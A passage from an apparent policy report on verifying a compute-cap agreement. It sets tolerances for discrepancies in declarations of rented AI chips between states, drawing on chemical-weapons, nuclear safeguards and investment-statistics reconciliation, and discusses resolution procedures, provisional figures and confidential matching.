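
To decide whether to keep asking about R's 1,000 unexplained chips, the secretariat needs a tolerance, meaning a size of discrepancy below which it opens no inquiry. The tolerance should be high enough that the secretariat doesn't spend its time on clerical errors, but low enough that a state can't hide chips among them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest working precedent, because exporting and importing states both declare their trade in the chemicals it covers. Its limits on discrepancies are round quantities, whereas nuclear accountants calculate theirs from measurement error.

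### Limits under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, from Schedule 1, whose chemicals have few peaceful uses, to Schedule 3, whose chemicals industry uses in bulk. Every year each member state declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it sent to and received from every other state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, compares the declarations and writes to both states if their figures differ by more than a fixed amount. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form*, this amount is the quantity above which states have to declare the chemical in the first place:

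| Class of chemical | Limit per year |
|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | 100 kg |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes |

The limit applies separately to each chemical and each pair of states. A transfer also counts as a discrepancy if one state declares more than the limit and the other declares nothing, as the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains.

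The OPCW's guidance gives an example with two Schedule 3 chemicals, methyldiethanolamine and triethanolamine. State A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine to state B, and B declares that it imported 20. The difference of 35 tonnes is over the limit, so both states receive a letter. A checks its records, finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were triethanolamine, and lowers its figure to 35 tonnes. The remaining difference of 15 tonnes is unexplained and equals 43 percent of A's corrected figure, but it is within the limit, so the OPCW no longer treats it as a discrepancy.

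A's mistake had also affected the triethanolamine figures. A had exported 31 tonnes but believed it had exported 11, so it entered "<30", as the rules allow. B declared 32 tonnes. The OPCW could not calculate a difference between 32 and "<30", so this error would have gone unnoticed if the discrepancy in the other chemical's figures had not prompted A to check its records.

Because the limits are fixed weights, they allow a larger percentage discrepancy in small flows than in large ones. If A declares 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and B declares 15, neither state receives a letter, even though more than half of the shipment is missing from B's declaration. Both receive one if A declares 10,000 tonnes and B declares 9,960, a difference of 0.4 percent.

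### Seven in ten large transfers do not match

The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, reports the results for 2019. The OPCW's annual reports give the results for trade in 2022 (OPCW, 2024) and 2023 (OPCW, 2025).

| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With discrepancies | Share of those above the threshold | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
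| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The rate has hardly changed, and the Stimson Center found similar rates in the years before 2019. Since every discrepancy involves two states, the average letter about trade in 2023 would have listed about 13 discrepancies.

Member states had already noted in 2013 that discrepancies were continuing, and in 2016 they asked for more attention to them, according to the OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures Regarding the Collection and Declaration* (2017). In 2017 a revision of the international customs codes gave separate codes to the most traded scheduled chemicals, although methyldiethanolamine still shares one with a close relative. The new codes should have made it easier for both states to name the same chemical, but they had no visible effect on the overall discrepancy rate by 2023, though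 some states may have adopted them late.

### Causes and the reply form

The OPCW reviewed states' explanations for the 2015 discrepancies and found that the most common causes were differences in how states apply the rules and collect their data. Many of these differences are lawful. For example, the Convention exempts mixtures that contain 30 percent or less of a Schedule 2B chemical, but a state may choose a stricter limit. In one of the OPCW's examples, state A sets its limit at 10 percent and declares exports of 25.8 tonnes, while state B uses 30 percent and declares imports of 21 tonnes. Both followed the rules, but their declarations differ by 4.8 tonnes, nearly five times the tolerance.

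States also differ in the smallest shipment that firms must report. The United Kingdom sets no minimum for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). Other states collect data only on larger transactions. Two states' declarations can differ even if they use the same minimum. In another OPCW example, both states wrongly apply the one-tonne limit to each trading company instead of to the national total. A declares exports of 1.2 tonnes and B declares imports of 2.6 tonnes, because the trade passes through companies of different sizes on each side.

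The rest of the OPCW's list is mostly clerical:

- **Drafting errors.** An official enters litres as kilograms or kilograms as tonnes. "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others.
- **Wrong weights.** A state declares the weight of a whole mixture instead of the scheduled chemical in it.
- **Shipments at the end of the year.** As in the Canada-China figures, the two states count the same goods in different years.
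- **Wrong partner.** A state names a country that the chemical only passed through, or does not know about goods in its own free port.
- **Missing declarations.** One of the states has not filed.

A single mistake can produce several discrepancies. One common flame retardant is a mixture of two scheduled chemicals, and the mixture has its own registry number. If A declares 58 tonnes of the mixture and B declares 22.6 tonnes of one ingredient and 35.4 tonnes of the other, their totals match exactly. The OPCW's comparison still shows three discrepancies, because each of the three entries appears in only one state's declaration. The 70 percent rate therefore probably overstates how many separate mistakes states make.

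States answer the letters on a spreadsheet. For each discrepancy, they choose a cause from a drop-down list, enter the quantity that cause explains and, if necessary, give a new figure. Choosing a cause such as a drafting error also gives the OPCW permission to amend the original declaration. If the cause is a shipment at the end of the year, the OPCW leaves the declarations unchanged and deducts the quantity from the discrepancies in both years. Every discrepancy has its own code, so officials can discuss it by email without naming the other state.

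A state chooses "not identified" from the list of options when it has checked its figures and found nothing wrong, which confirms its original declaration. If both states choose it, the discrepancy remains. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) suggests that states look for patterns in earlier letters, question their traders and consult the other state before they give up, and then tell the OPCW what they tried.

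### What a treaty can tolerate

The 70 percent figure for large chemical transfers covers declarations before states have answered the letters, and the known causes of discrepancies are mostly innocent, so it does not mean that 70 percent of the transfers are suspicious. The annual reports do not include the number of discrepancies that states later resolved, so outsiders cannot tell whether the final rate is 60 percent or 10 percent.

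The OPCW seems to treat the discrepancies as a data quality problem. In October 2024 it brought together 28 participants from 16 states in Madrid to share ways of resolving them (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025) reports that staff exceeded their target for how quickly they process industry declarations, but none of the verification programme's targets concerns how many declarations match.

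The treaty can work despite these discrepancies because it does not cap the trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between its members. A state that declares 20 tonnes instead of 55 has not exceeded any quota. The OPCW can also inspect chemical plants. Its inspectors made 200 industrial inspections in 2024 and recorded no "uncertainties", but in 108 cases they recommended that states add information to their declarations. These inspections check what happens at a plant, so they do not settle whether two states' trade figures agree.

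A compute agreement with caps would have to be stricter, since an error of a few thousand chips may decide whether a state has complied. The more serious problem with a 70 percent rate is that an alarm does little to distinguish one transfer from another. A diverted shipment in 2023 would have been one entry among 567, and the responsible state could have chosen an ordinary explanation from the reply form.

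### How nuclear accountants set an alarm

A plant that processes plutonium cannot balance its books exactly, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. At the end of each accounting period, its operators calculate what is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, even if nobody has taken anything. Statisticians therefore estimate its standard error, the typical size of the difference that measurement errors alone would produce. They then need to choose a quantity that matters, an acceptable rate of false alarms and a desired probability of detection. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first nuclear weapon. Common choices for the probabilities are 5 percent for false alarms and 95 percent for detection.

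If the errors follow a normal distribution, only 5 percent of them are more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. That gives the alarm level. But if a thief took exactly that amount, errors would push the measured loss below the alarm level half the time. To be 95 percent sure of an alarm, the actual loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

alarm level = 1.645 × standard error

loss detected with 95 percent probability = 3.29 × standard error

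Suppose a plant processes 7,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1 percent, or 70 kilograms. The alarm level is about 115 kilograms, and an alarm becomes 95 percent likely only when 230 kilograms are missing, enough for nearly 29 weapons by the IAEA's measure. Because even very good measurement is not enough at a large plant, inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent accounts.

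This method's advantage is that it makes the trade-off explicit. A nuclear accountant can calculate the chance of missing a diversion for any limit, while the OPCW gives no such figure for its 30-tonne limit.

### A tolerance for the 40,000-chip rental

H's figure is 40,000 chips and R's corrected figure is 39,000. Suppose that H's figure, taken from provider logs, has a standard error of 2 percent, and R's, taken largely from invoices, has one of 5 percent. These percentages are invented. If the two errors are independent, they combine as squares:

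H's standard error = 2% × 40,000 = 800 chips

R's standard error = 5% × 39,000 = 1,950 chips

combined standard error = √(800² + 1,950²) ≈ 2,108 chips

If chips count towards the renting state's cap, the secretariat worries mainly that R has declared too few, so it needs an alarm only for under-declaration. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the alarm level is 1.645 × 2,108, or about 3,500 chips. About 6,900 chips would have to be missing from R's declaration for the secretariat to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the shortfall.

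The residual discrepancy of 1,000 chips is well below the alarm level. Even if R had left nothing out, errors of the assumed size would make its figure fall short by at least that much about a third of the time. The uncertain handover date in the earlier reconciliation could raise the residual to 1,560 chips, which is still below the alarm level.

A discrepancy within the tolerance does not justify another inquiry, but it should not give R an extra allowance. R's corrected total of 89,000 chips already exceeds its cap of 88,000, even without the disputed 1,000.

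The tolerance looks less reasonable when compared with the American remote-access threshold of roughly 758 H100s. Assuming the rented chips are H100s, R could leave out a cluster of that size and raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to 10 percent. R could leave out four such clusters and still probably avoid an alarm. It would have to leave out about nine before the chance of an alarm reached 95 percent. A tolerance that keeps the accounts workable can therefore hide several clusters, each large enough for a prohibited training run within a quarter.

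Detecting one missing cluster with 95 percent probability would require a combined standard error of about 230 chips. H and R would each need figures accurate to about 0.4 percent. Most of the improvement would have to come from R, because its error is much larger. Halving H's error would reduce the combined error only from 2,108 to about 1,990 chips, while halving R's would reduce it to about 1,260.

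The percentages are the weakest part of the calculation. A nuclear laboratory can weigh the same sample repeatedly to measure how much its results vary, but no equivalent test exists for a declaration. The secretariat could audit a sample of contracts and compare them with what states declared. It would probably find that most entries were nearly exact and a few were badly wrong, for instance because an official missed a whole contract. A normal distribution describes such errors poorly, so the real false-alarm rate could differ considerably from 5 percent.

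A state could also gain by keeping poor records. If R's standard error were 10 percent instead of 5, the same method would raise the alarm level from about 3,500 chips to 6,500. The agreement should therefore fix the permitted error in advance and lower it over time, so that poor records lead to more inquiries instead of a higher tolerance.

### Fixed limits and percentages

The OPCW's limits are fixed quantities, but the limit calculated above grows with the size of the rental. With standard errors of 2 and 5 percent, it is about 8.9 percent of the chips a pair of states declares. The table compares it with a fixed limit of 758 chips.

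| Chips rented between the two states | False-alarm rate with a fixed limit of 758 | Alarm level with a limit of 8.9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | almost zero | 178 |
| 40,000 | 36% | 3,560 |
| 500,000 | 49% | 44,500 |

The fixed limit of 758 chips works well for small pairs but is almost useless for the largest, where ordinary errors are so much bigger that they would cause false alarms about half the time. The percentage limit keeps false alarms at 5 percent for every pair. But under it, the secretariat would investigate 178 missing chips in a small pair while ignoring 44,000 in a large one, enough for 58 clusters.

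The secretariat could use whichever limit is higher. The fixed limit would apply to pairs with fewer than about 8,500 chips, and the percentage limit to the rest. This would avoid trivial inquiries, but large pairs could still conceal too much. Neither limit can solve that problem as long as the secretariat compares only national totals.

### Checking each contract

Suppose the 40,000 chips consist of 20 contracts for 2,000 chips each, with independent errors of 2 and 5 percent on every contract. The combined standard error for one contract is then about 108 chips. If the secretariat kept the 5 percent false-alarm rate for each contract, it would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm per quarter in this pair alone. To bring that chance back to 5 percent, it would have to set the rate for each contract at about 0.26 percent. The alarm level would then be about 300 chips, and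 the secretariat would have a 95 percent chance of detecting 480 chips missing from one contract, compared with 6,900 missing from the national total.

This is a large improvement, but part of it depends on the assumed errors. If R's total is off by 5 percent because of unrelated mistakes in each contract, some of which cancel, the errors in individual contracts must be much larger than 5 percent. If this is true of both states, the alarm level for a contract would be about 1,350 chips. Whatever the error rates, the secretariat would still notice a contract that R had left out altogether, because H's entry would have no counterpart.

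The chemical treaty offers some support for this approach. States must notify the OPCW of each transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical. Both the sending and the receiving state had notified and declared 28 of 29 such transfers for 2023, and nine of ten for 2022. This is far better than the record for the annual totals of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, but the comparison is not quite fair, because Schedule 1 transfers are rare and tightly controlled. The figures also show only that both states reported a transfer, not that they reported the same weight.

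R could respond by hiding a few chips in every contract. If it left 150 chips out of each of the 20 contracts, no contract would reach the alarm level of 300, and the 3,000 missing chips would also be below the alarm level for the total. The secretariat should therefore check both the contracts and the total, and also look for a run of shortfalls that all favour the same state.

### Tighter limits for large clusters

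Checking every contract takes a lot of work, and small customers have no individual entries in the proposed declarations. An easier option is to set a strict limit on discrepancies for large clusters and a looser one for the combined line of small rentals. Large clusters can be held to the stricter limit because their customers usually have detailed contracts and staff who can answer questions.

Suppose that 30,000 of the 40,000 chips are in large clusters, with a standard error of 1 percent in each state's figure, and the other 10,000 belong to small customers, with standard errors of 10 percent. The alarm level would be about 700 chips for the large clusters and 2,300 for the small customers. A missing cluster of 758 chips would then trigger an alarm slightly more than half the time, compared with 10 percent of the time when the secretariat tests only the total. But each pair would need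 two tests, and if each had a 5 percent false alarm rate, they would produce twice as many false alarms as a single test.

Customers also have a reason to stay below the dividing line. If clusters of 758 chips or more had their own entries, three companies with 700 chips each could be missing from the combined line without necessarily setting off its alarm. Each could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 41 days. Counting all the chips in a corporate group together, as proposed earlier, would prevent one customer from using this gap, provided the states know which companies belong to the group.

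### Adding up several quarters

A state that hides the same chips quarter after quarter leaves a shortfall that always has the same sign. Honest errors should sometimes favour one state and sometimes the other, so they partly cancel when the secretariat adds up several quarters. If R leaves out 1,000 chips every quarter and the errors are independent, then:

chips omitted after n quarters = 1,000 × n

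alarm level after n quarters = 3,467 × √n

The omitted chips reach the alarm level after about 12 quarters, so R would have three years before an alarm became as likely as not. If R omitted 3,000 chips a quarter, the total would pass the alarm level in the second quarter, and detection would become 95 percent likely by the sixth.

If a state enters an invoice a quarter late, one of the causes on the OPCW's list, the shortfall in one quarter and the excess in the next cancel out in a running sum. But an innocent mistake that a state repeats adds up. If R's firms always reported used chip-hours instead of available ones, the sum would grow exactly as if R were hiding a rental. The secretariat would have to correct such errors before interpreting the sum. Testing the sum every quarter also makes a false alarm by chance more likely, so the limit would have to be somewhat higher than the formula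 gives.

The main drawback of running sums is delay, which makes them more useful for finding a standing stock of undeclared chips than for stopping a particular training run.

### The cost in false alarms

If 50 pairs of states report every quarter, the secretariat makes 200 comparisons a year. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it can expect about ten alarms a year even if every state is honest and the error estimates are right. The table shows what it would gain and lose by changing the rate, assuming for simplicity that every pair has the same standard error of 2,108 chips.

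| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Alarm level | Chance of detecting 5,000 missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2,700 | 86% |
| 5% | 10 | 3,500 | 77% |
| 1% | 2 | 4,900 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 6,500 | 24% |

Ten false alarms a year is a modest burden compared with the 567 discrepancies that the OPCW found in one year's declarations. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would avoid eight inquiries a year but reduce the chance of detecting 5,000 missing chips from about three in four to one in two. For an agreement meant to prevent secret training runs, the lost detection seems to matter more than the extra inquiries. The secretariat could even accept the 10 percent rate if its first step were a polite request for documents, since most alarms would have innocent explanations.

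However, the number of alarms depends heavily on the error estimates. If R-type errors were really 10 percent and the alarm level stayed at 3,500 chips, about 19 percent of comparisons between honest declarations would exceed it, giving the secretariat 38 false alarms a year. Checking individual contracts need not raise the number of false alarms. With 20 contracts in each of the 50 pairs, the strict rate of 0.26 percent per contract would again produce about ten a year.

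### Staying just below the limit

A dishonest state can use a published tolerance to work out how many chips it can omit. Omitting them seems risky at first, because the state does not know how errors will affect the comparison. If R omitted 3,000 chips, errors of the assumed size would push the discrepancy over the alarm level about 41 percent of the time.

But those errors include R's own, and a state that plans to cheat can keep perfect records in private. The only remaining uncertainty would then be H's error of 800 chips. Because the tolerance would still allow for bookkeeping errors that R no longer makes, R could omit about 2,150 chips, nearly three clusters of 758, and face only a 5 percent chance of an alarm each quarter.

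R could also spread its omissions across hosts. The OPCW's limit applies to each partner separately, so a state could in principle leave nearly 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical out of its trade with each of ten partners. Similarly, if R rented 40,000 chips from each of ten hosts and omitted 2,150 from each, 21,500 chips would be missing and most of the pairs would pass. Adding up R's discrepancies with all its hosts would expose this, because the alarm level for the sum of ten independent pairs is only about 11,000 chips. If R instead omitted 2,150 chips from a single host every quarter, the running sum would probably exceed its alarm level by the third quarter.

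Random checks are a better deterrent than a secret tolerance. States would learn roughly what the tolerance was from the discrepancies that led to questions, and a state under inquiry would suspect that the secretariat had chosen it to catch them. Suppose the secretariat instead published the tolerance and also asked for documents in a tenth of the cases that passed. With 50 pairs, this would add about 19 inquiries a year. If R hid chips in one pair every quarter for two years and always passed the test, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one of those declarations would be checked. Whether the check found the missing chips would depend on which contracts and logs the secretariat was allowed to see.

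## Resolving a discrepancy and deciding which figure stands

The original discrepancy of 14,000 chips between H and R was far over the tolerance and would have started a formal procedure. The 1,000 chips still in dispute are within the tolerance, so the secretariat would not open an inquiry. It would still need one figure for the accounts, and H has declared 40,000 chips while R has declared 39,000.

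### From notice to escalation

A workable procedure, with invented deadlines, might have four steps:

1. **Notice.** Within 10 days of the filing date, the secretariat tells both states that their declarations for a particular chip model and quarter do not match.
2. **Joint review.** Each state has 30 days to send the contracts, invoices and logs behind its figure. The secretariat then shows each state the other's figure, and their officials go through the records together, using reconciliation steps like those of the UN.
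3. **Correction.** A state that finds a mistake files a new version beside the original and gives the cause and the amount, much as states do on the OPCW's reply form.
4. **Escalation.** If the discrepancy is still over the tolerance 30 days later, the secretariat brings in the state of any reseller, asks the companies for their records and, if necessary, sends inspectors to the site.

The first three steps would take 70 days, so the secretariat would know which cases to escalate before the next quarter's declarations arrived.

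The notice should not include the partner's figure or indicate which state declared more. If R learned from the notice that H had declared 40,000 chips, it could claim to have found a mistake of exactly 14,000 and stay silent about any rentals that H had missed. If R has to send its contracts first, it commits itself to a list before it knows what H has declared.

The European Union gives more attention to larger discrepancies in investment statistics. Its statistical offices use the secure FDI (foreign direct investment) Network to exchange company records on operations of €2 billion or more. Accoto, Aruqaj and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving the quality of balance of payments statistics via granular bilateral analysis* that experts from the countries involved hold quarterly discussions about discrepancies in investment transactions above €10 billion. These thresholds focus the work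 on the largest sums, but as a result most exchanges involve the Netherlands, Luxembourg or Ireland. A compute agreement with only a high threshold would similarly neglect a pair of small states with one undeclared cluster.

Accoto and colleagues tested a three-way comparison in which statisticians check the figures of Austria, Italy and Spain against one another. If one country's figures differ from both partners' in the same way, its own methods are probably the cause. A meeting of three states would also suit rentals through a reseller, because the reseller's state may hold the contract that links the other two declarations.

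### How often states resolve their discrepancies

In May 2016 the IMF sent each of 47 economies a questionnaire and a table of its ten largest discrepancies in direct investment in each direction (*Work on Bilateral Asymmetries in the Coordinated Direct Investment Survey*, 2016). Australia's table, for example, showed that Australia had recorded $134 billion of American investment, while the United States had recorded $180 billion.

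| Response | Economies |
|---|---|
| Contacted | 47 |
| Answered | 42 |
| Identified the main reasons for their large discrepancies | 30 |
| Planned to correct or revise their data | 23 |
| Planned to do so in the December 2016 release | 12 |

Nearly all the economies answered, but only about half of those contacted planned a correction, and only a quarter planned to make it that year. Nineteen also planned to change how they collect or compile their data, which could help more than a single correction because it might keep the same discrepancy from returning. These were only plans, so they do not show how far the discrepancies shrank.

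A year later the IMF and the German central bank brought statisticians from 22 economies together in Hamburg. The statisticians held 85 meetings between pairs of countries, each lasting 45 or 50 minutes, and recorded the causes they found for their discrepancies on a form. When the IMF asked about progress in May 2018, 19 economies answered. Sixteen had taken some action, 11 expected their discrepancies to shrink, and seven planned to send revised data that year, according to the IMF's *Report on the Workshop on the Coordinated Direct Investment Survey Bilateral Asymmetries* (2018). The IMF warned that a revision could bring a country's figures closer to one partner's and move them further from another's. For compute, this is a reason to recalculate the discrepancy for every pair after a correction, including pairs that previously matched.

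The EU's FDI Network gives a better idea of outcomes, because its members compare individual companies and record how each comparison ends. In 2017 they exchanged 253 investment positions worth €1,565 billion, about 19 percent of the value of all positions within the EU. Eurostat's *FDI Network* (2018) reports these results:

| Outcome | Positions | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, directly or after an investigation | 103 | 36.2% |
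| Reconciled by a correction | 7 | 1.9% |
| Reconciliation failed | 116 | 49.3% |
| Still in progress | 27 | 12.6% |

Half of the value remained unreconciled even though these countries share a legal system, a secure channel and company-level data. Different methods of valuing companies accounted for about 35 percent of the failures by value. Compute declarations in chip-hours would avoid that problem, but the other failures made up about a third of all the value that countries exchanged. Some arose because one country counted a whole corporate group where the other counted a single company, or because a company was missing from one country's survey. Both errors could easily happen with rentals. The countries gave no sufficient explanation for 12 percent of the failures by value.

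These statisticians had no cap to enforce, so they could close a case by recording why their figures differed. A compute secretariat would also have to decide how many chips to count against R's cap.

### Choosing a provisional figure

*Consolidated Direct Investment Survey Data Augmentation* describes four ways to choose a single figure for each pair of countries, which the World Bank tried on the IMF's investment data. The first uses the reporting economy's figure and fills gaps with the partner's, and the second does the reverse. The third takes the larger of the two figures, and the fourth takes the smaller. For outward investment, combining the records increased the number of pairs with data from almost 4,400 to more than 9,200.

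The OECD converts the imports in its trade table to the same valuation as exports, adjusts for known problems such as re-exports and confidential trade, and then takes a weighted average of the two countries' figures. The weights come from "symmetry indices", which vary by reporter, partner and product. *The OECD Balanced International Merchandise Trade Dataset (BIMTS)* describes these indices as a measure of the quality of reporting.

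For the invented pair, suppose that past audits have given H a reliability score of 0.9 and R a score of 0.6. The weighted average is then:

(0.9 × 40,000 + 0.6 × 39,000) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 39,600

R also has 50,000 chips of its own, and H has 100,000 on its territory. If rented chips count toward the renting state's cap, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Rental | R's account | H's account | R's gain from omitting one more chip | H's gain from adding one false chip |
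|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's figure | 40,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 | none | 1 chip |
| Renter's figure | 39,000 | 89,000 | 61,000 | 1 chip | none |
| Larger figure | 40,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 | none | 1 chip |
| Smaller figure | 39,000 | 89,000 | 61,000 | 1 chip | none |
| Weighted average | 39,600 | 89,600 | 60,400 | 0.4 chips | 0.6 chips |

With the cap of 88,000 from the earlier example, R is over the limit under every rule. If the cap were 89,500, R would comply under the renter's figure and the smaller figure but not under the others. The weighted average would put R over by only 100 chips, so a small change in the reliability scores could determine whether R had broken the agreement.

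Using the renter's figure is the worst choice for honest reporting, because every chip R leaves out reduces the number it is charged for. Using the host's figure removes that incentive but gives H a reason to overstate its rentals if H is near its own cap. It also fails when R declares more than H. If H had missed a contract and declared 38,000 chips, the secretariat would charge R for only 38,000 even though R had declared 39,000.

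If the larger figure stands, R cannot lower its account by under-declaring unless H under-declares too. If the smaller figure stands, R's omission lowers the account even when H's records are complete. The weighted average weakens both states' incentives to misreport but removes neither. If R omitted another 10,000 chips, its account would still fall by 4,000.

The secretariat could instead give each state the figure that is less favourable to it. R's account would include 40,000 rented chips, while H could subtract only 39,000. The accounts would then add up to 151,000 chips, 1,000 more than exist, so the dispute would remain visible in the total. Neither state could improve its own account by misreporting, and both would have a reason to settle the dispute. But H could still inflate R's account by declaring 45,000, so the secretariat should not penalise R for disputed chips until it has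 evidence from outside the two declarations.

This rule would also overcharge honest states a little. When two records contain random errors, the larger one tends to be too high. With the standard errors assumed earlier, 800 chips for H and 1,950 for R, the average excess is:

√(800² + 1,950²) ÷ √(2π) ≈ 840 chips

That is about 2 percent of the rental. If R kept perfect records, the average excess would fall to about 320 chips. So R would gain from keeping better records, whereas a tolerance based on R's own errors rewards poor records.

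If one state has not filed, the secretariat can use its partner's figure, as the World Bank does. A renting state then could not reduce its account by not reporting a rental that the host had declared. The entry should show where the figure came from, because a copied figure does not independently confirm the partner's declaration.

### How to measure reliability

Any rule that gives more weight to the better reporter needs a way to tell which one that is. Meshcheryakova, in *Network Analysis of Bilateral Trade Data Under Asymmetry*, proposes one for trade between countries. In the 2018 data, both partners had reported 7,118 flows, and only 17 percent of these pairs of figures were within 20 percent of each other. Meshcheryakova first used a UN survey of statistical methods to identify 40 countries that follow the international recommendations closely. Other countries receive a score based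 on how well their figures match those of the 40:

coherence = 2 × sum of the smaller figures ÷ sum of both sides' figures

For each flow, the method then selects the record of the more reliable country. It never produces a figure that neither country reported.

For a single pair, this score is 1 minus the relative absolute difference that the OECD uses. H and R would each score 2 × 39,000 ÷ 79,000, or about 0.99. Because both get the same score, only comparisons with other states can show which is more reliable. For compute, the score would also be easy to manipulate. If R copied its partners' figures, it would score 1, and if H did not declare its rentals to honest partners, their scores would fall along with its own. Audits of a random sample of contracts are a better basis for judging reliability, because they compare a state's declaration with documents rather than with another declaration.

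Even a good score reflects only past behaviour. A state might report accurately for years, earn a high weight, and then exploit that weight when a large training run made cheating worthwhile.

### How an average can bury the evidence

An economist studying world trade usually needs one number for each pair of countries. If Canada and China record different figures for the same flow, a weighted average may be closer to the truth than either, and moderate errors in individual entries may not affect the conclusions much. The OECD's table provides these single figures, although the OECD thinks it better to improve the statistics at their source.

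In a compliance system, the difference between the two declarations is evidence that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose H declares 40,000 chips and R declares 35,000 because H lists a 5,000-chip contract that R does not. With the reliability scores above, the balanced figure is 38,000. But the true figure is 40,000 if the contract existed and 35,000 if H invented it. The balanced figure is wrong in either case, and anyone who saw only the balanced table would not know that a contract was in dispute.

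Balancing would also defeat the checks that combine several quarters. If R omitted the same 5,000 chips every quarter, the running sum of its shortfalls would grow quickly, but a balanced table would have only the single entry 38,000 for each quarter, with no shortfalls to add up.

The secretariat could still produce a balanced table for research if it kept the original declarations. The OECD provides its adjusted export and import figures on request, so users can see the two figures that were averaged. A compute secretariat should go further and keep each state's original declaration, every correction and the provisional figure in separate columns.

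### What confidentiality hides

Statistical offices often suppress a figure when publishing it would reveal a company's business. If only one Australian firm has invested in a small country, Australia's total for that country is the firm's investment. According to Angulo and Hierro, economies reported about 5 percent of the world's incoming direct investment at the end of 2015 without naming the partner, because the partner was unknown or confidential. The share was 70 percent in Cyprus and 98 percent in Malta.

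Suppression can make it impossible to compare two states' figures, though it does not change the world total, because the money is still in the table. Britain and Australia disagreed by $25.6 billion about British investment in Australia in 2014. Britain had suppressed the division of its figure into equity and debt, so the IMF's table could not show whether equity or debt accounted for the gap. In its trade table, the OECD assigns confidential flows to the most likely product and partner, but a secretariat could not count chips against a state on that basis.

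Rental statistics would probably need even more suppression, because a few large customers may account for most of the chips that one state rents from another. If ByteDance were the main Chinese customer in Malaysia, the total for Chinese rentals there would nearly reveal its own. States could therefore publish only broad totals and give the secretariat the full rows.

### Filing without seeing the partner's figure

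Suppose R's firms rent 43,000 chips from H, but H has missed one contract and declares 40,000. If R sees H's declaration before it files, it can also declare 40,000. The records then match, but both omit 3,000 chips. If R has to file first, or at the same time, it does not know which contract H missed, so leaving one out would probably still produce a discrepancy.

The investment survey comes fairly close to simultaneous filing. The IMF collects each year's figures in September and publishes them in December, so a country normally files before its partners' new figures appear. But countries can see their partners' figures from earlier years and revise their own later, and two governments could exchange drafts.

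For compute, the secretariat could open all declarations together after the deadline. On the filing date, states that did not trust it to keep the declarations sealed could each publish a digital fingerprint of their own, which is a short code that a standard program calculates from the file. Changing the declaration by a single chip-hour would change the code, so a state could not later substitute another declaration. Each file should contain a long random number, because otherwise a partner could work out the declaration by calculating the codes of many plausible ones until one matched.

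Sealed filing keeps the two records independent only if the governments want them to be, because H and R could still agree on a false figure before they file.

### Matching contracts without revealing customers

The most familiar way to compare confidential records is to give them to a neutral secretariat. The OPCW already compares states' chemical declarations, and the IAEA matches confidential reports of nuclear shipments. But the secretariat would hold a nearly complete list of who rents AI chips from whom, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

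In the EU's network, national statisticians exchange company records directly, so both sides see the figures. They use a secure channel, and the law permits the exchange for statistical purposes only. Secrecy laws often forbid this elsewhere, and participants in the Hamburg workshop warned that companies might be less willing to answer surveys if they knew their data would go abroad.

Those participants compared several figures without revealing confidential data: the number of companies in each country's records, the combined value of the ten or twenty largest, and the number of important companies in each industry. This helped them see whether one country had missed a large company or valued it differently. H and R could do the same with rentals. If H had 20 large contracts and R had 19, a missing contract would be a more likely explanation for the discrepancy than a general difference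 in how they count hours.

Encrypted matching could identify the missing contract without showing either state the other's list. Suppose every contract has the common reference code proposed earlier, in the form of a long random number. H chooses a secret number *a* and R chooses a secret number *b*. The matching then takes three steps:

1. H raises each of its codes to the power *a* and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large agreed prime number. R does the same with *b*. The results look random.
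2. The two states exchange their scrambled lists, and each applies its own secret number to the other's list.
3. They compare the doubly scrambled lists.

Because the order of the two operations makes no difference, a contract on both lists produces the same final number:

(code^a)^b = (code^b)^a

If H has 20 contracts and R has 19 of them, 19 numbers match. H can see which of its contracts has no match and report that one to the secretariat, while the other customers' names stay private. Cryptographers call this matching method private set intersection.

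The method requires identical codes, so a typing error would look like a missing contract. It does not compare the chip-hours or reveal a contract that both states have left out. If the codes were short or predictable, a state could add guesses to its own list to find out which contracts were on its partner's. No one has used the method to compare host and renting states' declarations, because no pair of states files them yet.

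To compare the hours as well, both states could load their declarations into a computer that each has inspected and that releases only the discrepancies. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes something similar on a larger scale, a data centre, still to be built, that states would verify together and use for confidential checks on AI computations.

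### Evidence from the data centre

If the documents do not settle a dispute, the secretariat needs evidence that neither government can easily alter. Suppose H says R's firm used 5,000 chips from January to March, while R says the contract ended in December.

Inspectors could visit the site and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states could start such inspections immediately if they granted access. Inspectors could also install cameras to make sure declared chips stay on site. A visit in May would show whether the 5,000 chips exist, but not who used them in February.

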